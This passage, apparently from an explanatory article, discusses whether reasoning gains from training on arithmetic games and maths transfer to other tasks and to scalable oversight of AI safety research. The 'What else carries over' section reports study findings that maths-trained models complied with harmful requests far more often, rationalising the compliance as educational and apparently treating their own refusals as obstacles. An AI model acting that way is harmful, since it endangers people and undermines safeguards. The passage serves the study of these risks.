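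Training on Countdown, a simple arithmetic game, almost tripled the model's score on the AIME and also improved its performance in programming and science. Countdown involves no geometry, algebra or graduate-level chemistry, so the model must have acquired that knowledge before this training. It seems to have learned from the game how to use that knowledge better, for instance by trying an approach, checking it and going back if it fails.

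This benefit depended on the model. InternLM2.5-20B, which was larger but weaker at reasoning, improved by less than one percentage point on both mathematics tests after training on Countdown. The researchers also trained four sizes of Qwen3 on the long mathematics solutions. The smallest, with 1.7 billion parameters, improved only slightly or got worse, and it kept writing long answers without using the extra length well.

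The amount of training also mattered. Performance outside mathematics often fell at first, then recovered and rose above its starting level. After one pass through the data, the amount of training used in an earlier study, the model had improved a lot at mathematics but little at other tasks, and had got worse at some. After eight passes, the gains were much broader. A researcher who stopped early could have concluded that the training did not transfer.

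### What else carries over

Ren and colleagues also found that, after training on long mathematics solutions, the models complied with harmful requests much more often, although the training problems had nothing to do with such requests. Training on the tidy solutions had a much smaller effect, so the mathematics itself was probably not the main cause.

The models often began with a warning, reasoned that the request might be for educational purposes, and then provided the harmful details. This kind of justification appeared in 6.3% of responses before training, 31.0% after training on tidy solutions and 67.3% after training on long ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, and treated their own tendency to refuse as one of them.

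That explanation is a hypothesis, and the models in these experiments had not yet had the safety training that developers usually give a model before releasing it. Such training might restore the refusals. But the result shows why improvement on one set of tests does not establish that a model is better in general, since the persistence that helps with a hard equation can be harmful on other tasks.

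### From mathematics to oversight

Scalable oversight would require models to generalise even further, from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot. Mathematics is a natural first test because experimenters know the answers to the hard problems and can easily repeat the test with different models, training methods and levels of difficulty.

A negative result would be quite informative. If a method of training on easy problems failed in mathematics, where the labels are reliable and the rules never change, there would be little reason to trust it with messier tasks. A positive result is harder to interpret, because mathematics has several features that make generalisation and checking easier:

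| | School or competition mathematics | Judging whether an AI system is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Exact, and known to the experimenter | Often uncertain, with experts disagreeing |
| Cost of checking | A program can compare answers or verify a formal proof | Requires experiments and judgement, and a mistake may cause serious harm |
| Combining the parts | Fixed rules connect one step to the next | Pieces of evidence overlap in ways that are hard to measure |

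In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute give the most detailed argument against extrapolating from checkable tasks. They discuss the plan to have AI systems do much of the research on making later systems safe. They call a task "crisp" if it has clear standards of success, as proving a theorem does, and "fuzzy" if it lacks them. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

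A model's skill at writing is weak evidence that it will generalise to tasks where human feedback is unreliable. Some people expect that training on more checkable tasks will eventually produce good performance on fuzzy ones too, and they point out that models already write well even though there is no exact test of good writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can usually recognise good writing, so developers can train models on human feedback directly.

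They also describe a measurement problem. Suppose we want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. We might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which we can check. But if those tests are poor measures of honesty, the model may become excellent at predicting their results without getting better at designing experiments. To find out whether the training had worked, we would need to judge the experiments it designs, which we could not do in the first place.

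Ren and colleagues' results do not remove this difficulty. Their models improved at programming and science after training on a number game, but the researchers knew this only because those tests had answers. On a test of open-ended responses scored by another model, training on the tidy solutions helped more than training on the long ones.

Breaking a hard task into parts may not help as much as it does in mathematics either. If every step of a proof is valid, the whole proof is valid. Evidence about safety does not combine so neatly. Imagine ten research papers, each reporting a result that is twice as likely if a model is safe as if it is secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If we start with even odds and the papers are independent, the odds that the model is safe become:

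2¹⁰ : 1 = 1,024 : 1

That leaves about a 0.1% chance that the model is unsafe. But if all ten papers depend on the same untested assumption, together they may provide little more evidence than one paper. The odds that the model is safe would then be about 2 to 1, leaving about a 33% chance that it is unsafe. Someone could check each paper carefully, find no mistakes and still be far too confident about the conclusion.

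Bowkis and colleagues think AI systems could make this problem worse, since copies of one model are likely to share the same blind spots. Training a model to win human approval would also tend to leave the mistakes that people are least likely to notice. The flawed proofs in *Escaping the Cognitive Well* are a small example of the same effect, except that a mathematician can eventually find the error.

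Their case is an argument, not an experimental result, so it doesn't show that generalisation from checkable tasks will fail. Habits such as looking for counterexamples and checking assumptions may carry over well, but it is difficult to find out whether they do before anyone has to rely on them.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest tests that would be closer to the real problem than mathematics. One is to use tasks that only experts can judge, with non-experts supervising and experts checking the results. Another is to give models research questions that scientists have answered since the models' training data ended. Both would include uncertain judgements and overlapping evidence, but still let experimenters check which answers were right.
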